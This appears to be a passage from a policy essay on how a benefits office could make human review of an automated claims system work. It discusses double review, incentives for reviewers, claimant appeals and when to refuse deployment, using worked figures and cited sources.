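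The success of radiologists and child welfare workers suggests that independent information is worth it. But that evidence comes from comparing different kinds of work, and these two groups also differed from the recruiters and lenders in training and experience. The office could test this by letting reviewers phone the claimants in a random half of the doubtful cases, then comparing how many mistakes remained in each half.

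A second person can also provide independent judgement. The EDPS distinguishes between having that person check the first one's decision and having both decide separately, without seeing each other's answers. Deciding separately prevents the second person from going along with the first, but it halves the number of claims the office can examine. If each reviewer caught 80% of wrong decisions and they missed mistakes independently, together they would catch 96% of the wrong decisions they read. In a random sample of 75 claims, they would catch between three and four wrong decisions, compared with six if they divided 150 claims between them. Two reviewers per claim would suit a small number of serious cases, such as accusations of fraud, better than the office's ordinary work.

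Reviewers also need a reason to use the information. In the theoretical model by Huang and colleagues, rewarding workers for checks that the employer can observe leads more of them to check the AI's work, whereas a tight time limit leads them to check less or not at all. The benefits office might count opened payslips and completed calls towards a reviewer's targets, as well as finished claims. Reviewers may then open payslips without reading them. Planted errors would help detect this, because a reviewer who opens every document and still misses most of the errors is probably not reading.

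### Appeals by the people affected

Claimants often know at once that a decision is wrong, because they know their own income and rent. The office doesn't have to pay to train them, and each looks at only one case. An appeal can therefore correct a mistake in one of the 1,850 claims that no reviewer read.

For this to work, the office has to tell people enough to recognise the mistake. A claimant who is told "your March payslip shows £2,400" can reply that the figure was £1,400, which is harder if she is told only "You do not meet the income condition". The EDPS says that explanations should let people understand, review and challenge a decision. It also suggests collecting their feedback to find patterns of error. For example, a sudden rise in successful appeals from self-employed people might reveal the faulty update that did not show up in the office's general error rate.

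There is some evidence that the people affected by AI decisions notice problems that official checks miss. In Langer and colleagues' seminar report, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University describes studies of online platforms in which users found and documented harms that formal audits often missed. She helped introduce WeAudit, a platform that lets users examine AI systems together. People who use social media every day may find this kind of checking easier than someone who applies for housing support once and gets one letter.

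An appeals process fails most often because people don't use it. Suppose 50 of the day's 100 wrong decisions are refusals. If only 5% of those claimants appeal, as Cigna reportedly expected of its patients, the office will hear from two or three. The others may be ill, afraid of the office or unable to read the letter, so the number of appeals is a poor guide to the error rate.

The person who hears the appeal may have no more time or information than the original reviewer. In *Green*, a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025), Ben Green says that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Someone who spends 54 seconds on an appeal, looking at the same screen, will probably uphold the refusal. If a proper appeal takes 45 minutes, 20 a day would need 15 hours, half of the current team's time. The claimant goes without money during the appeal unless the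 office pays her until it decides and accepts that it will not recover some of those payments.

### Deciding not to use the system

Some systems should not be used, even with excellent reviewers. The EDPS says that governments should prohibit systems that violate the law or fundamental rights, rather than hope that staff will correct the results. Its example is software that is supposed to recognise job applicants' emotions. If the software's readings have no sound scientific basis, a recruiter has nothing to correct them against. The article in The Parliament Magazine similarly argues that if tests show that overseers cannot prevent a system's biases, nobody should introduce it in its current form.

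Green's proposal would bar an agency from using a system unless it could show that its oversight worked. Most oversight laws would let it go ahead once it added a reviewer. But the agency usually runs the test after it has spent money on the system, and it may design an easy one. Public approval gives outsiders a chance to object, but only if they can see how the agency ran the test and have time to understand it.

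Refusing a system can also harm people. At half an hour a claim, deciding 2,000 claims a day by hand would take about 167 caseworkers. If they got 8% of claims wrong, compared with the system's 5%, they would make 60 more mistakes a day. An office should therefore compare the system with whatever would replace it, including the delays. A lower error rate is not enough to justify using the system if its mistakes mainly affect one group, or if nobody can explain them well enough for a claimant to appeal.

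The office could also use the system for only part of the work, for example by letting it approve claims but leaving every refusal to a person. If the system recommended refusing 150 claims a day, the five reviewers could spend 12 minutes on each, and a person would read every file before a claim was refused. The office would pay some people who were not entitled to the money, and unless it hired more staff, the reviewers would have no time left to find out how many.
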